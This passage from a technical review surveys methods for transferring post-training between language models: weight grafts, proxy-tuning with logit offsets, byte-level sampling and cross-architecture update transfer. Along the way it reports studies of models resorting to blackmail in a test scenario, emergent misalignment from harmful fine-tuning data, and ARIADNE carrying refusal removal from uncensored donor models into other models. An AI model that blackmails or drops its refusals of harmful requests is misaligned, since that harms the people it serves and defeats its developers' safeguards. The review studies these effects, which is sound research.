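The graft's intended effect was less consistent. On the final Think model it scored 51.0 for the behaviour, close to the 55.1 from direct training, but on the final Instruct model it scored 42.4 against 57.0. The target belief transferred even less well. The graft raised the Instruct model's probability that the documents' invented entities were real from 24.4% to 48.3%, compared with 92.6% after direct training. When the researchers judged the models' written answers, the Instruct model scored 0 for the target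 belief with the graft and 90 after direct training, and the Think model scored 10 and 100. A graft that barely installs a belief is less likely to disturb other beliefs, so the undisturbed preferences on the Instruct branch are weaker evidence than the matched comparison on Qwen.

### Training that undoes what came before

The strongest evidence against additivity comes from an attempt to improve a model's values. Desiree Cho and colleagues trained versions of Nemotron Super, NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight model, on documents about a constitution, a written set of principles for the model's conduct. They released checkpoints from before and after post-training, along with a control trained only on ordinary text. Nutter and colleagues measured how often the models resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, using 400 responses per model. Cho and colleagues measured the rates before SFT.

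| Stage | Control | Mid-trained on the constitution | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 19% | 0% | – |
| After SFT | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After RL | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

Exact additivity would make the last two columns equal. Call the weights before SFT M for the mid-trained model and C for the control, and let S_M and S_C be the changes that SFT made to them. The mid-trained model after SFT is M + S_M. The graft takes the finished control and adds the difference that the documents had made:

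C + S_C + (M − C) = M + S_C

Both models therefore contain the full constitutional update and differ only in their SFT change. If SFT had changed both starting models in the same way, S_M would equal S_C, and the final models would have identical weights and blackmail rates. Their blackmail rates differ by 30 points, so SFT must have changed the constitution-trained model differently from the control, in a way that undid most of the documents' effect on blackmail. The two models differed much less on the other alignment tests, averaging 94 for the mid-trained model and 98 for the graft after SFT.

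Nutter and colleagues present the graft as a way to predict the direction of a data set's effect before adding the data to mid-training. It got the direction right here, but a developer relying on it would have expected blackmail to almost disappear, whereas the real pipeline reduced it by only 5.5 points after SFT.

Other experiments show how easily later training can override earlier training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model still described and endorsed the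 charter in conversation as readily as before.

Baines and colleagues also ran SFT and RL on a grafted model, which Nutter and colleagues didn't do in their Nemotron test. They trained the base version of Gemma-4-26B-A4B on the charter, added the update to Google's post-trained model and then trained the result on the ambiguous examples. With SFT, the graft increased charter-following by 34% over a control graft, a weaker effect than in their other models. With RL and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8%, and both models came to prefer profit. They have no conventionally mid-trained version of this Gemma model, so they can't say how much of the weakness comes from grafting.

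Later training can erase a behaviour even when none of its examples conflict with that behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that ordinary fine-tuning could remove a set of values that Qwen3-32B had been trained to hold, while leaving its capabilities intact. The values survived better if the model had first been trained on documents about them. The model kept both its values and its capabilities when the values training included its own answers to ordinary questions, but training on the same kind of answers afterwards restored the capabilities and eroded the values.

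Results measured before post-training may also give the wrong ranking of methods. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models given extra documents about AI behaviour at different points in training. In base models, adding the documents late had the larger effect. After post-training, the models trained on them throughout pretraining did best, with a misalignment rate of 13.2%, compared with 15.2% for those trained on them only at the end.

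### Conversations instead of documents

Grafts learned from conversations behave differently from grafts learned from documents. Nutter and colleagues tested this with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on the same conversations in the same chat format.

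| Model and strength | Bad medical advice | Risky financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly, normal strength | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Graft, normal strength | 0.13% | 0.0% |
| Graft, 2.5 times strength | – | 12.2% |
| Graft, 3 times strength | 15.8% | – |

The figures are the share of answers to general questions that were misaligned but coherent. Too little training doesn't explain the missing effect. The graft's update was slightly larger than the directly trained one, and tripling the training time didn't help. The graft stayed coherent at the higher strengths, but strengthening the directly trained update by a quarter made the medical model noticeably less coherent. The grafted update evidently contained the misaligned behaviour, but at normal strength it did not overcome what post-training had taught the recipient. Nutter and colleagues saw the same mismatch with other chat-format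 data, but not with documents.

Other researchers have nonetheless used chat-format grafts at normal strength to improve skills. In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on 2,000 instruction examples and added the updates to the paired instruction-tuned models. Directly fine-tuning the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B lowered its average score on 19 benchmarks from 68.0 to 65.7, while the graft raised it to 69.4. The graft raised the average of each of seven models by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while direct fine-tuning lowered it for four of them.

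Wu and colleagues justify the method by the small difference between paired base and instruction-tuned weights, about 1.6% for Llama 3.1 8B by their measure. This is weak evidence on its own, since small weight changes can have large effects. Their training measurements are more informative. At the start of fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's post-trained version had a loss 22.6% higher than the base's on the same data, and a gradient 3.25 times as large. The post-trained model therefore fits the examples less well at first, and its larger gradient acts on weights that post-training has already adjusted.

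Plain grafting doesn't always improve skills, however. Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, trained on 2,000 worked mathematics solutions and found that a Shadow-FT graft lowered the average score of every Qwen2.5 model they tried:

| Model size | Instruction-tuned model | Plain graft | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7.9 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| 1.5B | 18.3 | 9.8 | 22.0 |
| 3B | 30.4 | 24.5 | 32.8 |
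| 7B | 41.3 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| 14B | 46.9 | 44.9 | 48.1 |
| 32B | 50.6 | 48.2 | 51.2 |

Wu and colleagues had reported a small gain for the 32B model, but they used a broader mix of training examples and benchmarks. Plain grafting was still much better than direct fine-tuning, which cut the 7B model's score to 21.2.

GIFT also trains an update on the base model, but uses the instruction-tuned model to decide which parts of each example matter. For every token y_t in a training answer, it records the probability q_t that the instruction-tuned model gives to that token, and then minimises

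−Σ q_t log p(y_t)

where p is the probability given by the base model with its new update. Tokens that the instruction-tuned model finds unlikely therefore have little influence. Under ordinary training, low-confidence tokens supplied 79.7% of the total loss, and GIFT cut this to 29.6%.

Most of the improvement doesn't require the instruction-tuned model. When Ruan and colleagues took the weights q_t from the base model instead, the 7B graft scored 41.0, 3 points above the plain graft and about equal to the unmodified model. Using the instruction-tuned model added another 1.9 points. That gain suggests that an update transfers better if its training takes into account the model it will be added to, which would be unnecessary if post-training were fully additive.

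### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Wu and colleagues found that adding the update at slightly more than normal strength gave better results, but left finding the best strength to future work. Ruan and colleagues note that GIFT requires an extra pass over the training data, which took about two minutes for 2,000 examples. They also note that they tested only simple addition of the update, not more elaborate ways of merging models.

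For document grafts, Nutter and colleagues caution that stronger expression of a behaviour often comes with more damage, so future comparisons should first match the strength of the behaviour. They haven't tested adding several document updates to one model. They also suggest that grafting may work because training on documents interacts little with general post-training. It may therefore fail where post-training has to act on something the documents taught. For example, training a model to stop cheating on its rewards needs a model that already cheats, but a graft would add the cheating only after that training had finished.

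## Transferring post-training through output probabilities

Adding weights works reliably only between models that share a pretraining run. Adding a donor pair's score difference to the recipient's scores does not require a shared run, so the donors can be much smaller than the recipient.

### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call this method proxy-tuning. It chooses each token as follows:

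1. The recipient, the small base model and the small post-trained model all read the text so far.
2. Each model gives a score, or logit, to every token in the vocabulary.
3. Subtracting the small base model's scores from the small post-trained model's gives the logit offset.
4. Adding the offset to the recipient's scores gives the combined scores, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum.
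5. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

In symbols, the combined scores are

s = s_recipient + α(s_post − s_base)

where α sets the strength. Liu and colleagues used α = 1 in their main experiments.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the recipient scores them (3, 1, 0), which gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The small base model scores them (2, 1, 0) and the small post-trained model scores them (1, 2, 0), so the offset is (−1, +1, 0). Adding the offset to the recipient's scores gives (2, 2, 0), and the probabilities become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first token was more than seven times as likely as the second before the offset was added, and afterwards they are equally likely.

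Adding scores multiplies probabilities, so at α = 1 the rule is the same as

p(v) ∝ p_recipient(v) × p_post(v) / p_base(v)

for each token v. Where post-training left the small model's probabilities alone, the ratio is 1 and the recipient behaves as before. Much of what the small model knows or gets wrong appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels.

The three models need the same vocabulary, but not the same architecture or ancestry. The offset also has to suit the recipient, but the formula applies it even if it doesn't. If post-training taught a small model to say it doesn't know the answer to hard questions, the offset will push a large model to say the same, even when the large model knows the answer.

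### Llama 2

Liu and colleagues' main test is now dated, but it has proper reference models. The donor pair was Llama 2 7B and its Chat version, and the recipients were the 13B and 70B base models. This table shows the 70B results, with the 7B Chat model's scores in the last column. AlpacaFarm consists of open-ended instructions, ToxiGen measures how often a model continues a list of hateful statements (lower is better), and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

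| Benchmark | 70B base | With 7B offset | 70B Chat | Gap closed | 7B Chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 82.5 |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 23.0 |
| ToxiGen | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 55.9 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 81.3 |

Liu and colleagues report that the offset closed 88% of the gap on average, and 91% at 13B. Those averages make the method look better than it is, because a base model that doesn't answer like an assistant starts near zero on some of these tests. By the same formula, using 7B Chat alone would close about 76% of the 70B model's gap. Combining 7B Chat with the 70B base model did improve on 7B Chat's score on every test where there was room to improve. On GSM8K the score rose from 23.0 to 32.0, but the 70B model with Meta's own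 post-training scored 51.8.

On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, the recipient with the offset gave true answers 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for 70B Chat, and its answers were almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights directly can damage knowledge that an offset leaves in place.

The offset changed the recipient's top-ranked token at 13.5% of positions on GSM8K and 24.6% on ToxiGen, mostly near the start of an answer. Applying it only to the first few tokens worked poorly because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition. In the 13B model's GSM8K solutions, the offset raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 before an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, and 0.056 after it, where only one result is correct. This fits the view that instruction tuning mainly affects style and reasoning rather than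 factual knowledge.

A test on programming shows the limits of the method. The donor was CodeLlama-7B-Python, a version of Llama 2 7B with much more training on code. Its offset raised the 13B base model from 33.7 to 65.7 on HumanEval, but CodeLlama-7B-Python scored 68.9 by itself. The 70B model reached 70.7 with the offset, compared with 89.2 for a 70B model trained on code directly. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, the small donor beat both recipients with the offset. Rearranging the formula as s_post + (s_recipient − s_base) helps explain this, because the combined model is then the small specialist plus whatever the larger model gained from extra general pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that this extra pretraining is of little use to a model that has already specialised.

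They also tested a recipient from another company, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It returned log-probabilities for only its top five tokens, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news and adjusted the scores of the four answer letters. The donor pair was Llama 2 7B before and after further training on articles retrieved for those questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the further-trained Llama model scored only 37.2%.

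### Reasoning models

Llama 2 Chat gave short answers, but reasoning models write long solutions in which they try approaches, check their work and backtrack, so an offset has to keep working over thousands of tokens. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took offsets from Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had trained directly from the base model, using RL on mathematics problems. The recipient in this table is the Qwen2.5-32B base model, and the last column shows the same model after its own RL training. The brackets give the share of the gap closed.

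| Benchmark | No offset | 1.5B donor pair | 7B donor pair | 14B donor pair | 32B with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 73.7 (40%) | 79.0 (82%) | 80.7 (95%) | 81.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 12.5 (38%) | 16.4 (54%) | 18.3 (62%) | 27.6 |
| AMC | 52.5 | 54.7 (13%) | 58.4 (35%) | 65.2 (74%) | 69.6 |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 25.1 (33%) | 32.0 (87%) | 34.2 (105%) | 33.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 36.7 (31%) | 41.7 (73%) | 43.5 (88%) | 44.9 |
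| GSM8K | 93.1 | 93.3 (8%) | 94.4 (50%) | 95.3 (85%) | 95.7 |

(The paper gives 84.1% for the smallest donor on Minerva, but the scores work out at 33%.)

Averaged over the six tests, the 1.5B pair closed 27% of the gap, the 7B pair 63% and the 14B pair 85%. The 1.5B donor was at a disadvantage because its RL had used a different prompt format, but the 14B pair still did better than the 7B pair, and the 7B pair closed 84% of the gap for a 14B recipient. An offset seems to transfer best between models of similar ability. Ouyang and colleagues also found that transfer closed more of the gap when the two offsets pointed in more similar directions.

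The result also holds with a different kind of donor. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered the same 32B base with a 1.5B model that had learned to reason from 800,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. On six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the recipient's average rose from 35.0 to 42.5, while the small donor averaged 33.1. This gain closes 45% of the gap to a 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples, but only 30% of the gap to one trained on DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 solutions. The second comparison is fairer because that model had the same training as the donor. The 30% is also close to what Ouyang and colleagues got from a donor of this size.

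The recipient with the offset outperformed both the recipient alone and the small donor model, so the offset did more than make the recipient imitate the donor. Zhang and colleagues counted words associated with backtracking, checking and trying alternatives. These words were nearly absent from the recipient's own answers but became common with the offset. On one polynomial problem, the donor answered 100 and the recipient alone answered 55. With the offset, the recipient abandoned two faulty attempts and reached the correct answer, 15.

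Transferring RL gave smaller gains when the larger model could already reason. When Zhang and colleagues added the offset from an RL-trained 1.5B model to a 32B reasoning model, the 32B model's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 45.8% to 47.5%. That is four more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts each).

The methods differ in how much the strength α matters, and an offset that is safe for one pair of models may harm another. Ouyang and colleagues found that any strength from 0.3 to 1.5 worked reasonably well on MATH500. *ProxyThinker* (2025), which steers models that reason about images, reports gains at every strength from 0.1 to 1.0. But in an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, the recipient scored 57.2 on AMC problems with no offset, 62.2 at full strength, 36.6 at half strength and 41.9 at 1.5 times full strength. The full-strength score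 fell to 50.9 when the offset was also applied to the first 100 tokens, because steering from the start could make the output repetitive.

Small offsets can have large effects because RL changes few of a model's token choices. Ouyang and colleagues fed the Qwen2.5-32B base model solutions written by its RL-trained version, one token at a time, and the base model's top choice for the next token matched the solution more than 95% of the time. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a related experiment where the base model writes the answer and the RL model replaces a token only where the two models' top choices differ. The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

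The 4% figure may understate how much RL changed the solutions. In Ouyang and colleagues' test, the base model was always given a prefix that the RL model had written, so it never had to find the path to a solution itself. Much of any text is also predictable, and the few tokens that aren't include those that begin a check or a new approach.

### Different tokenizers

*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) distinguishes two problems that arise because most model families have their own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. First, the models score different lists of tokens, so their scores can't be subtracted or added token by token. Second, they cut the same text at different places, so one model's tenth token may end in the middle of another's ninth.

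Zhang and colleagues approximately aligned different vocabularies by matching each token in one to the most similarly spelled token in the other. With this mapping, the small Qwen donor improved post-trained models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and LG by up to 25.9 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems. But tokens with similar spellings can differ in meaning or position, so the mapping can distort the scores.

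In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove the mismatch by converting every model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. A byte is the basic unit of stored text, and an ordinary English letter takes one. Their program, ByteSampler, works with tokenizers that use byte-pair encoding, the most common type.

Computing the probability of the next byte is difficult because the text so far may end partway through a token. After "Hello wor", a user expects "ld". But " world" was almost always one token in OLMo 2 1B's training data, so the model gives the token "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005 after the tokens "Hello" and " wor", compared with 0.03 for " world" after "Hello" alone. ByteSampler therefore considers every token sequence that the tokenizer could have produced and that covers the text so far, including sequences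 whose last token runs past the end. It groups these sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up their probabilities.

In a simplified example, the text ends in "th" and the model's possible tokens are "the" (probability 0.5), "they" (0.1) and "this" (0.2). The next byte is "e" with total probability 0.6 or "i" with 0.2, which become 0.75 and 0.25 after dividing by their sum. Any model can produce byte probabilities, whatever its tokenizer, so proxy-tuning can add and subtract byte scores exactly as it does token scores. The conversion loses almost no accuracy, as OLMo 2 1B needed 0.87 bits per character to encode English text with ByteSampler and 0.85 with its ordinary tokens.

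Hayase and colleagues tested the method on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base, with OLMo 2 1B and its Instruct version as the donor pair. The Llama model differs from the OLMo pair in developer, size, architecture and tokenizer.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B base | With OLMo offset | OLMo 2 1B Instruct alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 76.6 | 51.9 |
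| MMLU | 27.8 | 59.5 | 35.2 |

The GSM8K result is the strongest, since the combined model beat both of its parts by more than 20 points on a test where the base could already do the task. On AlpacaEval, the combined model scored no higher than the small donor alone. The MMLU gain probably comes mostly from answering in the required form, since Lin and colleagues measured 66.8 for the same Llama base with a different set-up, higher than it scored here even with the offset. Hayase and colleagues didn't post-train Llama with OLMo's recipe, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the base and a directly post-trained Llama the offset closed.

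In general, the subtraction requires the models' outputs to share coordinates. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) applies it to image and video generators, which refine noise into a picture in many steps. The large model and the small pair must use the same latent space, the compressed format in which they represent pictures, just as language models must share a vocabulary.

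### How weight deltas and logit offsets are related

Adding a weight delta and adding a logit offset look like unrelated operations, but for a small delta they make nearly the same change. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, derive the connection. Let P(v; θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to token v after some text, and let Δ be the post-training delta. If Δ is small enough, then

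log P(v; θ_post) − log P(v; θ_base) ≈ Δᵀ∇log P(v; θ_base)

The left side is how much post-training changed the token's log-probability. It equals the logit offset up to a constant shared by all tokens, which softmax cancels. The right side is the inner product of the delta with the gradient of the log-probability. Post-training therefore favours the tokens whose log-probability rises fastest in the direction it moved the weights.

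The two methods differ on a recipient whose weights have drifted by δ. The logit offset is the delta's effect on the donor's own base, whereas adding the delta to the drifted weights produces that effect plus the interaction term δᵀHΔ from the drift calculation above. In the earlier example of a hidden unit that outputs a × b, drift halved the effect of the weight delta, but adding the output difference would still raise the output by the full amount. An offset therefore avoids the decay that drift causes in weight transfer, but it also can't benefit when drift would have made the delta work better.

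Ichinose and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that Δ is small compared with the weights. Small size alone isn't enough, as Altaf's random change of the same size showed.

Their experiment gives some direct support. They used a donor pair to generate answers, choosing at each step the token whose log-probability post-training had raised most, among those that were plausible under the post-trained model. They then fine-tuned a model on these answers and compared its weight change with the donor's delta. The weight change was more similar to the delta than when the post-trained model generated the training answers normally, and this advantage grew with the amount of data.

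### The cost of running three models

Liu and colleagues found that generation took about 2.4 times as long for a 13B recipient with a 7B pair, and about 1.5 times as long for a 70B recipient. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a 1.5B pair slowed a 32B recipient from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second. Most of this delay comes from running the models one after another. In a pilot, Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the delay by running the models at the same time, but this took three GPUs instead of one.

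Larger donors transfer more but need more computation. Ouyang and colleagues got their best results from a pair of 14B models, which adds 28 billion weights to a 32-billion-weight recipient. Training the donor also takes computation, but much less than training a large recipient. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on GSM8K in 2.6 hours, while training even a LoRA update for the 70B model took 39 hours on the same hardware. The advantage is greatest when one donor serves many recipients or when nobody can train the recipient at all. For a heavily used model, the extra computation per token would eventually add up to more than training the recipient would have taken. Byte-level transfer is slower still, because it needs a separate prediction for each byte and an English token averages about 4.5 characters.

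### Training on the offset

The offset can also be used to train the recipient, so that only one model is needed afterward. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) have the recipient write its own solutions. At each position, a small model's checkpoints from before and after RL score the recipient's most likely tokens. Training then raises the probability of the tokens that RL made more likely in the small model and lowers the probability of the others, with a penalty for moving too far from the recipient's starting point.

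If training reached its ideal optimum, the probability of a whole response y would be

p(y) ∝ p_recipient(y) × (p_post(y) / p_base(y))^(1/α)

where α is now the strength of the penalty. This is the proxy-tuning rule applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. The distinction matters because a good token is one that leads to a good solution, not just one that RL favoured at that position. In practice, though, Feng and colleagues credit each token only with its own offset, as proxy-tuning does.

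The main experiment tests whether the change RL made to a small model can be transferred to a larger one. A 1.5B model scored 28.5 on AIME 2024 before RL and 51.3 after it. The 7B recipient already scored 56.7, and training it to copy the small model lowered its score to about 50. Training it on the difference between the small model before and after RL raised its score to 63.1. The same difference raised Qwen3-4B from 72.5 to 77.6 and Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3 to 58.3, the latter in about four hours on eight GPUs. The change RL made to a small model can therefore improve a model that already performs better.

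*Waypoint-OPD* (2026) refines the signal with a third checkpoint, taken partway through the small model's RL run. It suppresses the offset where the early and late parts of the run moved a token preference in opposite directions. In all six combinations of subject and recipient, it had the highest average score of the distillation methods compared.

Ichinose and colleagues turn the offset into ordinary training data instead, so the recipient doesn't need to share the donor's architecture or vocabulary. They generated answers to about 250,000 instructions with three donor pairs from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and fine-tuned three smaller base models on those answers. The resulting model won more comparisons on AlpacaEval than one trained on the donor's ordinary answers in all nine combinations of donor pair and base model, and in eight after a correction for length. The results were mixed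 on MT-Bench, a smaller test of two-turn conversations.

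## Carrying weight updates between different architectures

Unlike a logit offset, a weight update leaves only one model to run, but it must be converted if the recipient's matrices have different dimensions from the donor's. A 1,000-by-1,000 update can't be added to a 1,500-by-1,500 matrix, and if the recipient has twice as many layers, half of them have no counterpart in the donor.

Several methods therefore translate the update before adding it. Most of them run the same inputs through both models and record the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on. They look for a map that turns one model's activations into the other's, then build an update that changes the recipient's activations the same way the original update changed the donor's.

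Earlier work gives some reason to expect such a map to exist. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared two image models of the same shape trained on different image datasets. Both models represented largely the same inputs as similar, but their raw activations had almost no similarity until a rotation aligned them. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used simple linear maps to transfer probes (small classifiers that read activations) and steering vectors (directions added to activations) between small and large models. Weight matrices can be transferred in the same way. *Transport and Merge* (2026) proves that transporting a matrix is the same as converting the recipient's activations to the donor's coordinates, applying the donor's matrix, and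 converting the result back.

### THESEUS

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, call their method THESEUS. For each layer, it describes an update τ by the table

G = H_in τᵀ H_outᵀ

where H_in holds the layer's inputs, with one row per token, and H_out holds its outputs before the update. The entry in row i and column j measures how far the change at token i points along the original output at token j. The size of G depends on the number of tokens and not on the width of the model, so tables from a narrow and a wide model are directly comparable. The goal is a recipient update whose table matches the donor's.

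Many different updates to the recipient can reproduce the donor's change equally well. In an invented example, the donor's layer has one input and one output, and fine-tuning raises its only weight by 0.5. The recipient's layer has two of each. Whenever the donor's input is h, the recipient's is (0.6h, 0.8h), and the recipient's second output corresponds to the donor's output. Adding 0.3 and 0.4 to the two weights that feed the second output changes it by 0.3 × 0.6h + 0.4 × 0.8h = 0.5h, as in the donor. Adding 0.3 + 0.8k and 0.4 − 0.6k instead has the same effect for every k, because the extra terms cancel on these inputs. But with k = 1,000, the update would severely distort the layer's output on any input slightly off the line (0.6h, 0.8h).

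Real activations leave the same kind of freedom when the sample is small. In one test, the ordinary least-squares solution produced an update whose norm, or overall size, exceeded the donor's by about 63,000. THESEUS removes the freedom by allowing only maps that preserve lengths and angles:

1. Run a few batches of 32 examples through both base models and record each layer's inputs and outputs.
2. Compute C = H_in,Aᵀ H_in,B, where A is the donor and B the recipient. It records how strongly each donor coordinate varies with each recipient coordinate.
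3. Factor C into UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and keep only T_in = UVᵀ. This is the length-preserving map that brings the donor's inputs closest to the recipient's, the solution to what mathematicians call the orthogonal Procrustes problem.
4. Do the same for the outputs to get T_out.
5. Translate the update as τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in.
6. Add τ_B to the recipient at a strength chosen on validation data.

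(The paper's main formula has the transposes the other way round, but only this order fits the matrix sizes the paper defines.) In the example, T_in is (0.6, 0.8) and T_out is (0, 1), which gives the solution with k = 0. The translated update then has the same norm as the donor's. If the recipient is narrower than the donor, the map drops the parts of the update that don't fit.

The main tests used CLIP models, which match pictures with text, on eight image-classification tasks. The table shows average accuracy when the recipient was wider than the donor and was pretrained on a different dataset. The methods that need activations used five batches.

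| Update added to the recipient | Accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | – |
| Donor's update, padded with zeros | 58.5 | −1% |
| Random update | 59.0 | 1% |
| Random update, translated by the learned maps | 58.9 | 1% |
| Least-squares solution | 56.8 | −6% |
| Least-squares solution with a size penalty | 60.3 | 5% |
| THESEUS | 66.6 | 25% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 90.4 | 100% |

With 50 batches, THESEUS closed 34% of the gap. The controls rule out the possibility that just any perturbation, or any use of the maps, would help. Another experiment supports the earlier argument about shared pretraining. Between two models with the same shape but different pretraining data, plain addition closed about 1% of the gap, while THESEUS closed up to 47%.

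For language, the researchers fine-tuned T5-3B, an older text model, on five tasks that mostly ask whether one sentence follows from another, and translated the updates to the smaller T5-Large. They then froze T5-Large and trained a new classifier on its activations. With 20 batches of training, average accuracy was 57.9% without the update and 79.9% with it, compared with 87.9% for a fully fine-tuned T5-Large. With 100 batches, the update added only four percentage points, because the classifier could learn much of the task without it.

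With the donor's classifier instead, accuracy rose from 42.4%, the score with an untrained classifier, to at most 58.8%. Direct fine-tuning reached 91.1%. The paper doesn't report how the donor's classifier performs on the unmodified T5-Large, so some of the gain may come from the classifier rather than the translated update. The only writing test was news summarisation, where a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries rose from 0.105 to 0.144. The paper calls this a 36.5% improvement, but it closes 22% of the gap to direct fine-tuning, which scored 0.282.

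### Copying the change in activations

The same group has since abandoned the idea of translating the update itself. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, introduce ARIADNE, which measures what fine-tuning did to the donor's activations and fits a new update to reproduce it. The method pairs each recipient layer with the donor layer at the same relative depth. It finds a Procrustes map Q between the two base models' activations, then computes the change the recipient should show:

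D = (donor's activations after fine-tuning − before) × Q

It then chooses a change ΔW to one matrix in the recipient's layer, the last one in its feed-forward part, by minimising

‖HΔW − D‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

where H holds that matrix's inputs and λ penalises large changes. This is ridge regression, which has an exact solution, so no training is necessary.

The paper also tests THESEUS and BiCo, a method from Son and colleagues. Each gradient step changes a weight matrix by the product of its input activations and the gradients at its output, so BiCo aligns the inputs by activations and the outputs by gradients.

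This is the only study here that transfers instruction following and refusal behaviour. It uses Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. For IFEval and refusals, the reference is the fine-tuned model of the recipient's size, which is also the donor when the transfer runs in the opposite direction. The refusal donors are Instruct models that no longer refuse harmful requests, and the score is the share of these requests that the recipient doesn't refuse.

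| Test | Donor and recipient | Recipient alone | THESEUS | BiCo | ARIADNE | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.5B to 1.5B | 25.4 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 43.5 (98%) | 43.8 |
| IFEval | 1.5B to 0.5B | 19.5 | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.6 (89%) | 31.9 |
| GSM8K | 1.5B to 3B | 73.9 | 72.9 | 73.3 | 75.1 | – |
| GSM8K | 1.5B to 0.5B | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.0 | 34.2 | – |
| Requests not refused | 0.5B to 1.5B | 27.9 | 27.5 | 35.0 | 67.9 (61%) | 93.3 |
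| Requests not refused | 1.5B to 0.5B | 54.2 | 52.1 | 54.6 | 67.5 (29%) | 99.6 |

The brackets give the share of the gap closed. On IFEval, the result is nearly as good as direct fine-tuning, although the models come from separate pretraining runs and have different widths. The IFEval figure averages the share of individual instructions the model obeyed and the share of prompts in which it obeyed every instruction. The second share is usually lower, as it is for both base models, but it is higher for the recipients with ARIADNE's update. That can happen if failures cluster in prompts with many instructions, but it is unusual enough that the 98% needs replication.

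The mathematics donor, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, scored 76.3 on GSM8K, and its update raised each recipient's score by only about one point. Rinaldi and colleagues attribute the 0.5B model's small gain to its limited capacity, but that can't explain the small gain of the 3B model, which already scored close to the donor.

With image models, replacing Q with a random map removed nearly all of the gain, and pairing early layers with late ones removed most of it. The paper has no such control for the language results, where it matters more because a damaged model may also refuse less. The 1.5B recipient's score on ARC Challenge fell from 38.7 to 35.9 when its refusals dropped. A random update of the same size would show how much of the drop in refusals comes from damage.

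The comparison between methods is also less certain than the table suggests. On a transfer between image models of different width and depth, THESEUS gained 6.6 points in its original paper but 1.7 in the ARIADNE paper, although both used the same number of batches and had nearly identical baselines.

### Cross-LoRA

Cross-LoRA uses no inputs at all. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, wanted to move LoRA updates between models when the training data is no longer available, so they aligned the base models' weights instead of their activations. For each matrix, the method:

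- computes the 320 strongest input and output directions of the donor's and the recipient's base weights, again by singular value decomposition
- finds the linear maps that carry the donor's directions onto the recipient's with the least squared error
- projects the LoRA update onto the aligned directions.

The second step is weaker than it sounds because a perfect fit is guaranteed even for unrelated models. The donor's directions are perpendicular to each other, so a linear map can always send them exactly onto any 320 directions in the recipient. In effect, the method pairs the two models' directions in order of strength, with no evidence that paired directions have the same function. The paper's projection formula also requires the two models to have the same width, since otherwise the matrix sizes don't match.

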